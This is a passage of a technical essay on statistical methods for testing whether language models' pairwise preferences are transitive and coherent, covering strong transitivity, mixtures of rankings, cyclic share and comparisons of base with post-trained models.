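The exact probabilities violate strong transitivity in every row. But in the last row, a researcher with twenty answers per pair would usually see KitKat win every comparison and find no violation. Sharpness also affects the size of the shortfall, though not whether there is one. A smaller shortfall after post-training could therefore mean better-ordered preferences or only sharper choices.

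Token probabilities help because they still let a researcher distinguish 98.9% from 99.99%. If the model answers directly, raising the temperature before sampling also helps, because it brings the probabilities back to a range where twenty answers are informative. At temperature zero, a researcher can detect only majority cycles.

### Strong transitivity in seven models

The largest test of strong transitivity in language models is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young. They tested seven open-weight models, all trained to follow instructions or to reason, on four lists of 50 items. Given two items from a list, the models chose the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person a runaway car should hit.

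Every model compared all 1,225 pairs on each list. The prompts used four wordings, both orders, and randomly chosen letters as labels, and the team sampled repeated answers to each prompt at the model's default temperature.

They measured violations with the strong-transitivity deficit. For each triple, they labelled the items i, j and k in order of their average win rate against the rest of the list. The deficit is the average shortfall over all triples:

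D = mean of max( max( p(i over j), p(j over k) ) − p(i over k), 0 )

Random variation in a finite number of answers makes D positive even for a chooser with a perfect ranking, so the team estimated how large D would be by chance. They fitted a curve that predicts each choice probability from the difference between the two items' average win rates, requiring only that the curve never fall and that it equal one half at a difference of zero. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve, with the same number of answers per pair as the real data, and compared the simulated values of D with the observed one.

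This comparison accounts for much of the effect of sharpness. A language model with flat choices gets a flat curve, which predicts large deficits from noise alone, so it fails only if its deficit is even larger. Chawla and colleagues rejected the single-ranking model in nearly all combinations of language model and task. They also repeated the test separately for each wording and order, to check that the violations didn't come from combining answers to different prompts. In the 27 combinations their table lists, the deficit exceeded the simulated average under every wording and order, and all the tests were significant at the 5% level.

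The test may be unreliable when choices are near-deterministic. Its curve uses differences in win rate in place of differences in utility, which the paper justifies by assuming that utilities lie close together relative to the noise. When choices are near-deterministic, win rates, like fitted utilities, show little more than rank, so neighbouring options differ in win rate by about the same amount whether the model is nearly indifferent between them or strongly prefers one. A sharp chooser with a single, unevenly spaced utility function could therefore depart from the simulated data. The paper checks its mixture model on simulated choosers but does not report a similar check of this test.

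### Items with different amounts of noise

The paper states that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity. This holds when independent noise has the same distribution for every item. The choice probability then increases with the utility gap, and if y's utility lies between those of x and z, the gap between x and z is at least as large as the gap between y and either of them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls this special case linear stochastic transitivity.

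By contrast, a Thurstonian model with the following unequal variances reproduces the snack data exactly, to the nearest percentage point.

| Option | Mean utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat | 2.79 | 0.3 |
| M&M's | 2.02 | 0.3 |
| Fruit snacks | 0 | 99.7 |

KitKat beats M&M's 84% of the time because both utilities are stable. KitKat and fruit snacks are further apart in mean utility, but the utility of fruit snacks varies so much that KitKat wins only 61% of those comparisons. The choices therefore violate strong transitivity, even though the mean utilities give a single ranking and the noise is independent.

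The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* also allows unequal variances, so only a violation of moderate transitivity would rule it out. Let a and b be the mean gaps between x and y and between y and z, and let each pair's spread be the square root of its summed variances. The spread for x and z is at most the sum of the other two spreads. The ratio of a + b to that spread is therefore at least the smaller of the gap-to-spread ratios for the other two pairs, so p(x over z) is at least the smaller of their two probabilities, as moderate transitivity requires.

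Chawla and colleagues report no separate test of moderate transitivity, so their results are evidence against Bradley–Terry and other models with identical noise, but don't show that a single ranking with unequal noise would fail. The cycle they found in gpt-oss-20b's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman is stronger evidence, because a Thurstonian model with a single ranking can't produce a majority cycle, even with unequal noise. However, this is one of 19,600 possible triples, and its importance depends on how many similar cycles remain after allowing for sampling noise.

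### Mixtures fitted to the same choices

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Before each choice, the simulated chooser picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, or otherwise follows that ranking's utilities uₖ:

p(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ( uₖ(x) − uₖ(y) ) ]

They summarised each fit by its effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The table gives this number, followed by how much the strong-transitivity deficit typically exceeds the simulated value.

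| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 / 0.078 | 4.1 / 0.021 | 1.6 / 0.024 | 3.0 / 0.017 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 / 0.026 | 2.0 / 0.019 | 2.0 / 0.012 | 2.2 / 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 / 0.086 | 1.0 / 0.041 | 1.0 / 0.028 | 1.0 / 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 / 0.033 | 1.0 / 0.031 | 3.1 / 0.011 | 1.0 / 0.011 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 / 0.092 | 1.0 / 0.077 | 3.5 / 0.058 | 4.9 / 0.063 |
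| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 / 0.039 | 4.5 / 0.055 | 1.9 / 0.038 | 3.0 / 0.030 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 / 0.086 | 3.0 / not listed | 1.0 / 0.017 | 1.1 / 0.0002 |

If several rankings caused the violations, models with more rankings should tend to have larger excesses, but the correlation across the 27 complete entries is only about 0.3. For eight of these entries, the fit found only one ranking, yet the excess was still between 0.011 and 0.077. A single Bradley–Terry ranking can't violate strong transitivity, with or without added coin tosses, so something else must account for those cases. Four of the 28 fits failed the paper's checks for reliable estimation.

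The evidence from prediction is better. The team divided the pairs into five groups, held out each group in turn, and compared the squared error of their mixture with that of a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with and without coin tosses. The mixture matched or beat the single rankings in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. Sharper choices can't explain these gains, because the team tested both predictors on the same answers.

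On jokes and city populations, the gains in prediction were small or absent. The paper says the fits there were close to a single ranking, but the table shows more than one ranking for five of the seven models on jokes and at least two for four of the seven on populations. The gains don't clearly support these extra rankings.

The factual tasks also show that fitting several rankings to a model's choices doesn't imply that the model has several sets of values. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third by population, while the main ranking placed it 41st. Denver is 19th among US cities. Triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion about particular items. A single ranking with a large variance for Denver's utility would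 be a simpler description. Comparing its held-out error with the mixture's would test whether the extra rankings are needed.

Choices between pairs can't fully identify a mixture of rankings. If a model follows one ranking half the time and its reverse the other half, every choice probability is 50%, just as if it had tossed a coin each time. In simulations, Chawla and colleagues recovered the rankings well with up to four components, but failed when coin tosses dominated. They also assumed that the mixture model was correct.

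Another possible explanation, from Si, is that some pairs are harder to compare than others. A chooser might pick x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 60% of the time because x and z have little in common. No mixture of rankings can produce those probabilities, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and the limit for a mixture is 1. But in the two human experiments Si reanalysed, differences in people's preferences explained the data better than differences in difficulty.

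### Moral choices before and after averaging

*Do large language models rank moral values?* provides evidence against the mixture explanation. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, judged which of two moral violations was worse. The violations represented seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. Each model produced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, for a total of 60 sets. The choice probabilities were read directly from the models.

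A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets, but a mixture of rankings fitted only 13. The second result also applies to the mixture in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, because coin tosses and Bradley–Terry choices can both be written as mixtures of strict rankings. If a set fails the general mixture test, adding more rankings of the kind Chawla and colleagues used can't reproduce its probabilities exactly.

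However, the test is exact, so a model with near-certain choices can fail it because of a small deviation. If a model picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time each, it must pick x over z at least 98% of the time to pass. A model at 97% fails, although a mixture could still predict its choices very closely. The 13 of 60 result therefore shows that mixtures rarely describe the choices exactly, but not that they predict them badly.

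Far more sets formed a ranking (36 of 60) than chance would produce. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if the majority direction on each pair were random, only about 0.24% of sets would form a ranking. A set fails if even one of its 35 triples forms a cycle, so a set that fails can still be mostly ordered.

Those rankings weren't stable, however. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's sets, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.86. If the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model with a strong tendency to choose by position would show this kind of reversal and still pass the transitivity test in both orders.

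When the researchers averaged each pair's 12 probabilities, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture model. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. Averaging conflicting probabilities gives a value closer to one half, which makes the mixture inequality easier to satisfy.

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers combined across wordings and orders, so some of the rankings in a mixture may come from combining the prompts rather than from the model. Their separate tests for each prompt show that changes in wording and order don't explain all the violations of strong transitivity. Fitting a mixture to each prompt's answers separately would show how many rankings come from each source.

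### Scores for a random chooser

Some economic tests ask a model to spend money instead of choosing between pairs. Buying one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals that the first is at least as good to the chooser. Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), the chooser must not later buy the second bundle when the first costs less than the budget, and the same applies to longer chains of choices. Choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function can explain them.

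Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes an efficiency index that measures how close choices come to satisfying GARP. The budgets used to judge what was affordable are shrunk just enough to remove every contradiction, and the index is the fraction of the budgets that remains. A score of 1 usually means the choices are consistent. Andrews cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in four kinds of spending task, but warns that each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets.

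How impressive 0.997 is depends on what a random chooser would score. Suppose the chooser has $12 to spend on each of two occasions. Apples cost $2 and bread costs $1 the first time, and the prices are reversed the second time. The choices contradict each other only if the chooser buys more than four apples the first time and more than four loaves the second time. If every way of dividing the money is equally likely, each of these purchases has a one-in-three chance, so a contradiction occurs one time in nine. The random chooser's average efficiency index is about 0.98. With more budgets, a random chooser has more chances to contradict itself and scores lower on average, so the same 0.997 is better evidence of coherence.

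*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) built this comparison into its test. In October 2024, 39 models rated five moral statements, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model answered once without restrictions, then in 160 further rounds had to pick a complete set of answers from a limited list. Seror compared each model's rationality index with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. To pass at the 5% level, a model had to score higher than 95% of the simulated choosers.

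Seven models passed at that level, and two of them also passed at the 1% level. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed at 5% on average, and the chance of seven or more passing would have been about 0.3%, assuming the models were independent. As a group, the models therefore did better than random choosers, but a single model's pass at the 5% level is weak evidence about that model.

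Like the coin-tosser in *Utility Engineering*, the random chooser lacks both sharpness and coherence. A model with a stable utility function but variable choices could fail Seror's test, while a sharper model with the same utility function could pass. A chooser that always spends its whole budget on apples also passes a budget test, with an efficiency index of 1, whether it loves apples or buys them out of habit, ignoring the prices and the alternatives.

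A better benchmark is a simulated chooser that is about as noisy as the model. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, compares the model's share of cyclic triples with those of two simulations that use the same pairs and the same number of answers. One simulation chooses either film with equal probability, and the other samples its answers using the probabilities given by the model's fitted Bradley–Terry utilities. If the model's choices contain more cycles than the second simulation's, noise around one Bradley–Terry ranking is not enough to explain the cycles.

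This benchmark can still fail to detect circular preferences, because its utilities are fitted to the choices being tested. For the earlier circle of 499 options, the simulation would pick either option in every pair with equal probability and produce about the same share of cycles as the real choices.

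## Comparing models with different sharpness

Weak stochastic transitivity gives the same result at any sharpness, but it only shows whether each triple passes or fails. To judge how much more coherent one model is than another, researchers need a score that stays the same when all the log-odds are multiplied by the same factor. Economists had a similar problem comparing groups of people whose choices were not equally noisy.

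### Taste and scale in economics

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several attributes, and the researcher estimates how much weight they give to each attribute. As with language models, the researcher can estimate only the product of these weights and a scale, so smaller estimates may mean weaker tastes or noisier choices. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is variation in scale.

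The usual remedy, from Swait and Louviere (1993), is to test whether two groups have the same taste weights while letting their scales differ. *Discrete choice models* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016) describes the steps. The researcher fits a separate model to each group, then a shared model with the same weights and scale for both groups, then a shared model with the same weights but a different scale for each group. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether each shared model fits significantly worse than the separate ones. If only the equal-scale model does, a difference in scale is enough to explain the difference between the groups.

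The same test could compare a base model with its post-trained version, with utilities in place of weights. For 500 outcomes, the separate fits have 998 free utilities, and the shared fit has 499 utilities plus one relative scale. Passing would mean the choices are compatible with sharpening alone. But the test doesn't measure coherence, because it only checks whether the two models have the same preferences. Two models with perfectly coherent but opposite rankings would fail, and two models that make the same circular choices could pass.

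Two groups can also pass the test when one of them has no preferences. In a survey of 318 people about conservation projects, Davis and colleagues separated out 68 whose answers looked random. The test rejected shared tastes when both groups had the same scale (a statistic of 209 against a threshold of 11.07), but not when each group had its own (8.34 against 9.49). The fit had given the random group a scale about 40 million times smaller than the other group's, and at a scale that small, any set of weights is compatible with random answers.

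A less extreme case is harder to notice. In a simulation with 5,000 people in each group, one group cared about four attributes and the other ignored two of them. The test still found no difference in tastes once the scales were allowed to differ (p = 0.9995), and estimated a plausible relative scale of 0.32. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting every group's scale and recalculating each group's weights, with their uncertainty. A base model with nearly even choices could pass the test for the same reason as the noisier group, so a pass is informative only if the base model's utilities are well estimated.

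### Matching sharpness

Anyone with language models' token probabilities can recalculate the models' choices at another temperature and compare their cycle rates at equal sharpness. Economists can't adjust the noise in people's choices this way.

The researcher needs each model's log-odds for the same pairs, averaged over the two orders. They choose a target for mean sharpness, the mean of |2p − 1|, and search for the temperature at which each model reaches it. Mean sharpness falls steadily as temperature rises, so only one temperature per model matches the target. The two-product formula from the section on cycles then gives the expected cycle rate for each triple without new answers from the models.

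The correction fully removes the difference in sharpness between the 62% model and the 99% model. Raising the 99% model's temperature by a factor of 9.4 reduces its 99% choices to 62%, and both models then have a cycle rate of about 21%. Giving two models the same temperature is not enough, because they can still differ in scale.

The target sharpness also affects how well the cycle rate distinguishes a cycle from a ranking. At a mean sharpness of 0.20, the hidden cycle from the section on cycles has a cycle rate of 28%, and a perfect ranking of three evenly spaced options has a rate of 23%. At 0.97, the rates are 95% for the cycle and 0.1% for the ranking. Reporting the cycle rate at several levels of sharpness avoids having to choose one target.

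Matching models on mean sharpness removes differences in the overall scale of their utilities but not in how the utilities are spaced. Suppose two models each rank three options perfectly and have a mean sharpness of 0.60. The cycle rate is 11.2% for a model whose options are evenly spaced and 4.8% for one that has two options tied and the third much worse. A moderate difference in cycle rate between matched models could therefore come from one model having more near-ties on the list.

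A more basic objection is that equally sharp choices need not be equally good. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) study choosers who receive some information about two options and then pick the one with the higher expected utility. They prove that the randomness of choices, the chooser's confidence and the expected benefit of the choices are in general unrelated. For example, someone who learns nothing about the options will pick the same one every time, while someone who receives useful but noisy information will vary their choices and do better on average. Matching two models' sharpness makes their cycle rates easier to compare, but it doesn't make the models equally well informed about the outcomes.

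### Correcting for the noise ceiling

A researcher who has repeated answers but no token probabilities can compare a utility model's accuracy with the noise ceiling. Dividing one by the other seems natural, but gives too much credit to flat models, because guessing already earns 50%. Subtracting that 50% from both works better:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − ½) / (ceiling − ½)

The table applies both versions to the choosers from the section on utility models, scored on single answers.

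| Chooser | Accuracy | Ceiling | Accuracy / ceiling | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 100% | undefined |
| Ranked pair, log-odds 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Ranked pair, log-odds 2.5 | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Circular triple, log-odds 0.5 | 54% | 62% | 87% | 33% |
| Circular triple, log-odds 2.5 | 64% | 92% | 69% | 33% |

Under simple division, random choices get a perfect score, and the circular chooser looks less coherent as it becomes sharper. The circular chooser's corrected accuracy stays at one-third because the best ranking matches two of its three preferences and contradicts the other. If the preferences differ in strength, the corrected score can change somewhat with scale.

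Accuracy and the ceiling must refer to the same kind of answer, so GPT-4o's published accuracy on majority choices can't be used with the model's average confidence in this formula.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from only a few answers per pair. With ten answers, a model that picks the better option 62% of the time has a recorded sharpness of about 0.31 instead of 0.24, which puts the ceiling at about 65.5%. Even if the researcher knew the true ranking, the corrected accuracy would be about 77% instead of 100%. A safer check is to use the majority of five answers to predict the other five. This gives about 55%, so the two methods put the ceiling between 55% and 66%. Both methods are almost exact for a model that picks the better option 99% of the time, so having too few answers brings back the bias against flat models.

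Split-half reliability applies the same idea to correlations. The researcher randomly divides the answers to each question into two halves, calculates the same quantity from each half, and correlates the results across questions. Each half contains only half the data, so the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full set:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures split-half reliability in a study of how irrelevant context changes language models' answers. Each question was run 20 times with the context and 20 times without it. The correlation between halves averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which implies a reliability of about 0.84. On another exam, HLE, the correlation between halves averaged only 0.50. Reliability on MMLU-Pro was at least 0.75 for all eight models, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would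 have appeared as at least 0.22. The observed correlations between models were near zero, so sampling noise could not explain them.

Reliability also limits how closely two models' utilities can appear to agree. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people and image models judge authenticity, approximates the highest observable correlation between two noisy measurements as the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If one model's utilities have a reliability of 0.9 and another's 0.5, this limit is 0.67, so an observed correlation of 0.60 could reflect a true correlation of 0.89. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger. Some of that trend could arise because larger models give less noisy answers, and dividing each correlation by its limit would test this.

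Split-half reliability depends on how the researcher splits the data. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures how strongly evidence affects a model's decision to act and how much evidence the model requires. When it split records at random, the reliabilities of these measures were 0.959 and 0.991. Many records shared the same description of a situation, and keeping those records in the same half lowered the reliabilities to 0.906 and 0.973. In a preference study, a random split would put the same wordings in both halves, so a response to one wording would look like a stable preference. Keeping all responses to a given wording in the same half avoids this.

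A model that always makes the same circular choices has a reliability close to 1, so high reliability is not evidence of coherence. The correction doesn't hide this failure, because dividing by a number close to 1 leaves the model's poor fit almost unchanged. For very flat models, the reliability may be close to zero, and dividing by it can turn a small error into a huge corrected score.

### Excess cycles over a simulation

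Researchers can also use the benchmark from the previous section, a simulated chooser with the model's own fitted utilities, to compute a score. The score is the observed cycle rate minus the average rate across many simulations. Researchers should also report how often the simulated rate equals or exceeds the observed one.

The size of this excess still depends on sharpness. For example, suppose the log-odds are 0.5 for option 1 over 2, 0.5 for 2 over 3, and 0.4 for 1 over 3. The majority choices form a ranking, but the log-odds don't fit a single Bradley–Terry scale, on which the last value would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The table gives the expected rates with one answer per pair, using the Bradley–Terry utilities that best fit the exact probabilities.

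| Log-odds multiplied by | Cycle rate | Simulated cycle rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1% | 23.4% | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 10.7% | 4.9% | about 6 points |
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.00003% | 0.03 points |

All three rows have the same pattern of preferences. As sharpness increases, the excess first grows because there is less noise to hide the pattern, then nearly disappears because cycles become rare. Using the ratio instead doesn't help, since it rises from 1.03 to more than 1,000. Researchers therefore need to match sharpness before using the excess to rank models.

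The fit can also hide real cycles. A strong penalty on large utilities makes the simulated chooser noisier than the model, so the simulation produces too many cycles and the excess comes out too small. Comparing the sharpness of the simulated and recorded choices would reveal this.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies this approach to language models in its strong-transitivity test. It also reports a second statistic, the "multiplicative cycle residual", which appears to measure the gap between the two products in the cycle formula. These products are equal when log-odds add up along a ranking. The observed residual also exceeded the simulated average under every wording and order in all 27 listed combinations of model and task.

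Neither statistic can rank the models by coherence, because the study did not match them on sharpness. The tiny excess for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations could mean that the model orders cities almost perfectly, or that its choices were too close to certain for violations to show.

### The cyclic share of log-odds

If token probabilities are available, their log-odds can give an index of coherence that doesn't depend on scale. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) treats comparisons as flows between options and splits them into a part that comes from a single list of scores and a part that runs in circles. The paper describes the size of the circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

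The split is a least-squares fit. When every pair has a comparison, the score of each option is its average log-odds against all the options, counting the comparison with itself as zero. In the example above, the calculation goes as follows:

- The scores are 0.3 for option 1, 0 for option 2 and −0.3 for option 3.
- The scores imply log-odds of 0.3 for 1 over 2, 0.3 for 2 over 3, and 0.6 for 1 over 3.
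- Subtracting these from the actual log-odds leaves 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, which is a flow of 0.2 around the circle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1.

The flow comes from the curl, which is the sum of the log-odds around the circle: 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. Each of the three pairs carries a third of it. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, so the circular part has a well-defined share:

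cyclic share = (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) / (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.12 / 0.66 = 18%

Multiplying every log-odds by the same number multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the share does not change. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the same decomposition to rank language models by performance, but works with differences in win rates, p − (1 − p), instead of log-odds. For preferences, using those differences would make the share depend on sharpness.

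| Log-odds multiplied by | Cycle rate | Cyclic share, log-odds | Cyclic share, win-rate differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 11% | 18% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 18% | 11% |

The last column ends at 11% because any ranking of three options has that cyclic share when the choices are certain. The share rises to 31% for 30 options, so choices recorded at temperature zero have a substantial cyclic share even if the ranking is perfect. Pokharel and colleagues instead use the coefficient of consistency, which they describe as a summary of the same circular part. It is simpler to calculate and gives a perfect ranking the best possible score, but it ignores the strength of each preference.

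The cyclic share also distinguishes two effects of post-training described in earlier sections. Suppose a model chooses option 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, each 60% of the time, so its cyclic share is 100%. Multiplying its log-odds, as annotators' taste for typical text would do, leaves the share at 100%. Adding rewards of 5, 5 and 10 to the log-odds of 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 1 over 3 reduces the share to 0.3%. The circular part keeps its original size, but the rewards add a much larger ranking. Reporting the sizes of both parts along with the share would show this.

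A cyclic share above zero doesn't mean that a model's preferences are circular. Additive log-odds are a stricter requirement than transitivity, and the example with a share of 18% has a clear majority ranking. A chooser that picks the better option with the same probability in every pair satisfies even strong transitivity, yet its cyclic share is 11% for three options. With three options, a share below one-third rules out a majority cycle, and a share above two-thirds rules out a majority ranking. A share in between is compatible with either.

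The index is also scale-free only if sharpening multiplies the log-odds. In a Thurstonian model, log-odds grow faster than the gaps in utility. With three evenly spaced outcomes, the cyclic share is 0.3% when the model picks the better of two neighbours 84% of the time. Doubling the gaps raises that rate to 98% and the cyclic share to 2.0%, even though the ranking is still perfect.

Sampling noise causes a larger problem. On a long list, almost all the random error in the log-odds ends up in the circular part, because that part has many more degrees of freedom than the scores. Suppose a researcher estimates log-odds from twenty answers per pair on a perfectly ranked list of 30 options. Noise alone would give a cyclic share of roughly 40% if the log-odds are typically 0.5, but 10% if they are typically 2.5. Unanimous answers make the problem worse, since their estimated log-odds are infinite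 unless the researcher adds an arbitrary correction.

Statistical models that estimate the transitive and circular parts of preferences together can take the number of answers into account. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a circular part to the Bradley–Terry model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar combination to model the human preferences that guide a language model's training, rather than the language model's own choices.

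Jiang and colleagues show that when some comparisons are missing, the rest can be consistent on every triple and still contain a larger cycle, for example through six options. The leftover from the least-squares fit includes these larger cycles, but a cycle count based on triples misses them. The share also tends to depend on which pairs are in the data, so models should be compared on the same pairs.

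### Models with fixed answers and hidden probabilities

Many proprietary models do not reveal token probabilities, but researchers can still estimate them by repeated sampling if the answers vary. Buchanan and Foster recovered the risk preferences of proprietary models this way, with the same statistical methods that economists use for people. But if a model gives the same answer every time, researchers have no variation from which to estimate its sharpness, so they can learn more only by changing the questions.

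One option is to compare outcomes that are closer in value, where contradictions are more likely. The researcher can sort the outcomes by the model's own choices, then test triples of neighbours. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, the instability in models' preferences was observable only near indifference. If the answers really are fixed, sampling noise can't explain any cycle that appears. But neighbours may be much closer in value for one model than for another, and fixed answers don't show how close they are.

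Researchers can also vary the wording of a question to get different answers from a model. The frequency of each choice across wordings can then stand in for a choice probability. Researchers should first count cycles within each wording, because combining rankings that disagree can create new cycles. They should also not treat the answers as independent samples, since one wording may shift many choices in the same direction. With these frequencies, the methods in this section can compare how sensitive models are to wording, but not how noisy they are when the wording stays the same.

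The most informative change is to use graded outcomes, which vary in amount. If a researcher has a model choose between a car and increasing sums of money, the sum at which it switches to the money shows how much it values the car. If the model has no position habit, its log-odds are zero at that sum, so multiplying them by any scale leaves the switching point unchanged. Researchers can then test coherence by comparing switching points for different items. A model that values a car at $4,000 and a motorbike at $3,000 should choose the car over the motorbike.

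A habit of answering "A" moves the switching point, but asking in both orders can correct for this. The simulated model in the section on decisive answers values the car at $4,000 and leans strongly towards "A". At temperature zero, it would start choosing the money at about $2,200 when the money comes first and at about $7,300 when the car comes first. The midpoint of these two sums on a logarithmic scale is $4,000. The correction is exact here because the habit has the same strength at every sum and the preference grows with the logarithm of the money. A real model may not meet either condition.

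The same approach works when outcomes differ in more than one respect. In Buchanan and Foster's example prompt, one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Suppose a model always picks the first portfolio when given these figures, but picks the second when only the second's return is lowered, to 9%. No utility function that favours higher returns can explain both choices, and detecting the contradiction doesn't require any probabilities.

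Switching points can also measure how strong a preference is. Chambers and colleagues show that the payment someone would require to switch from their choice can measure how much they benefit from being able to make it. The result assumes the payment is in units of utility. A researcher using dollars would need to know how much each extra dollar is worth to the model, which may differ between models.

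Using graded outcomes helps only if the model responds to the amounts. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, the evidence for acting ranged from −3 to +3. Of the 21 models whose threshold was well determined, 19 answered "Yes" significantly more often at 0 than at −1, but none did so at +1 compared with 0. On either side of that jump, stronger evidence made no reliable difference, and a step function predicted held-out answers as well as a smooth curve did. In nine of the models, the smoothed rate of "Yes" answers never reached one half, so the estimated threshold came from the fitted curve and not from a switch in the answers. If a model treats amounts of money the same way, a researcher may find where it switches, or that it never does, but won't learn how quickly its preference grows with the amount.

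## What changes between the base model and the post-trained model

Post-training could sharpen the preferences a base model already has, change which outcomes it prefers, or make its preferences fit together better. *Utility Engineering* tested only chat models, so it could not distinguish these effects. Later studies compared base models with post-trained ones, but their designs were less informative than token probabilities allow.

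### Regressing one model's choices on the other's

The most direct design puts the same pairs of outcomes to both models. The researcher reads the log-odds for each pair in both orders, averages the two, and fits a line:

post-trained log-odds = b × base log-odds + residual

The line has no intercept because swapping x and y reverses the sign of both log-odds. The slope b measures how much post-training sharpened the base model's preferences. The residuals show the preferences that post-training added or changed. The last step is to compare the cyclic share of the log-odds (the scale-free index from the previous section) before and after post-training.

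The table applies this to three options. The base model's log-odds are 0.5 for option 1 over 2, 0.5 for 2 over 3 and 0.4 for 1 over 3, which give a sharpness of 0.23 and a cyclic share of 18%. The residual share is the fraction of the squared post-trained log-odds that the line does not explain.

| Effect of post-training | New log-odds | Sharpness | Slope | Residual share | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
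| Multiplies everything by 5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.0 | 0.82 | 5.0 | 0% | 18% |
| Adds rewards that follow the ranking | 2.5, 2.5, 4.4 | 0.89 | 6.5 | 14% | 0.4% |
| Adds a reward for option 2 only | −2.5, 3.5, 0.4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 96% | 0.6% |
| Adds rewards that reverse the ranking | −1.5, −1.5, −3.6 | 0.74 | −4.5 | 25% | 0.7% |

Sharpness rises in every row, so it can't distinguish them. The first two rows have similar slopes and the same ranking, but post-training makes the log-odds consistent with a single utility function only in the second. In the third row, the slope is 1 even though sharpness almost triples, because the extra sharpness comes from a new preference for option 2.

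Measurement error can make sharpening look like a change of preferences. Suppose the true slope of the post-trained log-odds on the base log-odds is 5, but half the variation in the measured base log-odds comes from the wording of the prompt. The fitted slope would then be about 2.5, and half the variation in the post-trained log-odds would seem to be new. Dividing the fitted slope by the reliability of the base log-odds corrects the slope, if the researcher estimates reliability from separate wordings.

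A more serious problem is that a base model may not be answering the question. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base and instruct models as judges of written work. In the 12-billion-parameter pair, the base model failed a basic check on all three tasks and the instruct model passed. The paper therefore does not treat the difference as an effect of post-training on preferences, because post-training had also made the model able to do the task. A preference study needs a similar check, such as pairs like $500,000 against $10. If the base model's log-odds are near zero even on those pairs, the regression is little evidence of what it prefers.

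### The precedent from calibration

Researchers had already seen post-training change the scale of a model's probabilities on factual questions. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A version trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected its calibration.

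A temperature of 2.5 divides every log-odds by 2.5, so one would expect this result if preference training had mostly increased the scale s. Multiplying the log-odds of the 62% model from the first section by 2.5 would turn its 62% choices into 77% choices, well short of 99%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a similar loss. On a subset of MMLU, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. Later in 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence levels chat models stated in words were often better calibrated than their token probabilities. The models therefore still had some information about their uncertainty that their token probabilities no longer showed.

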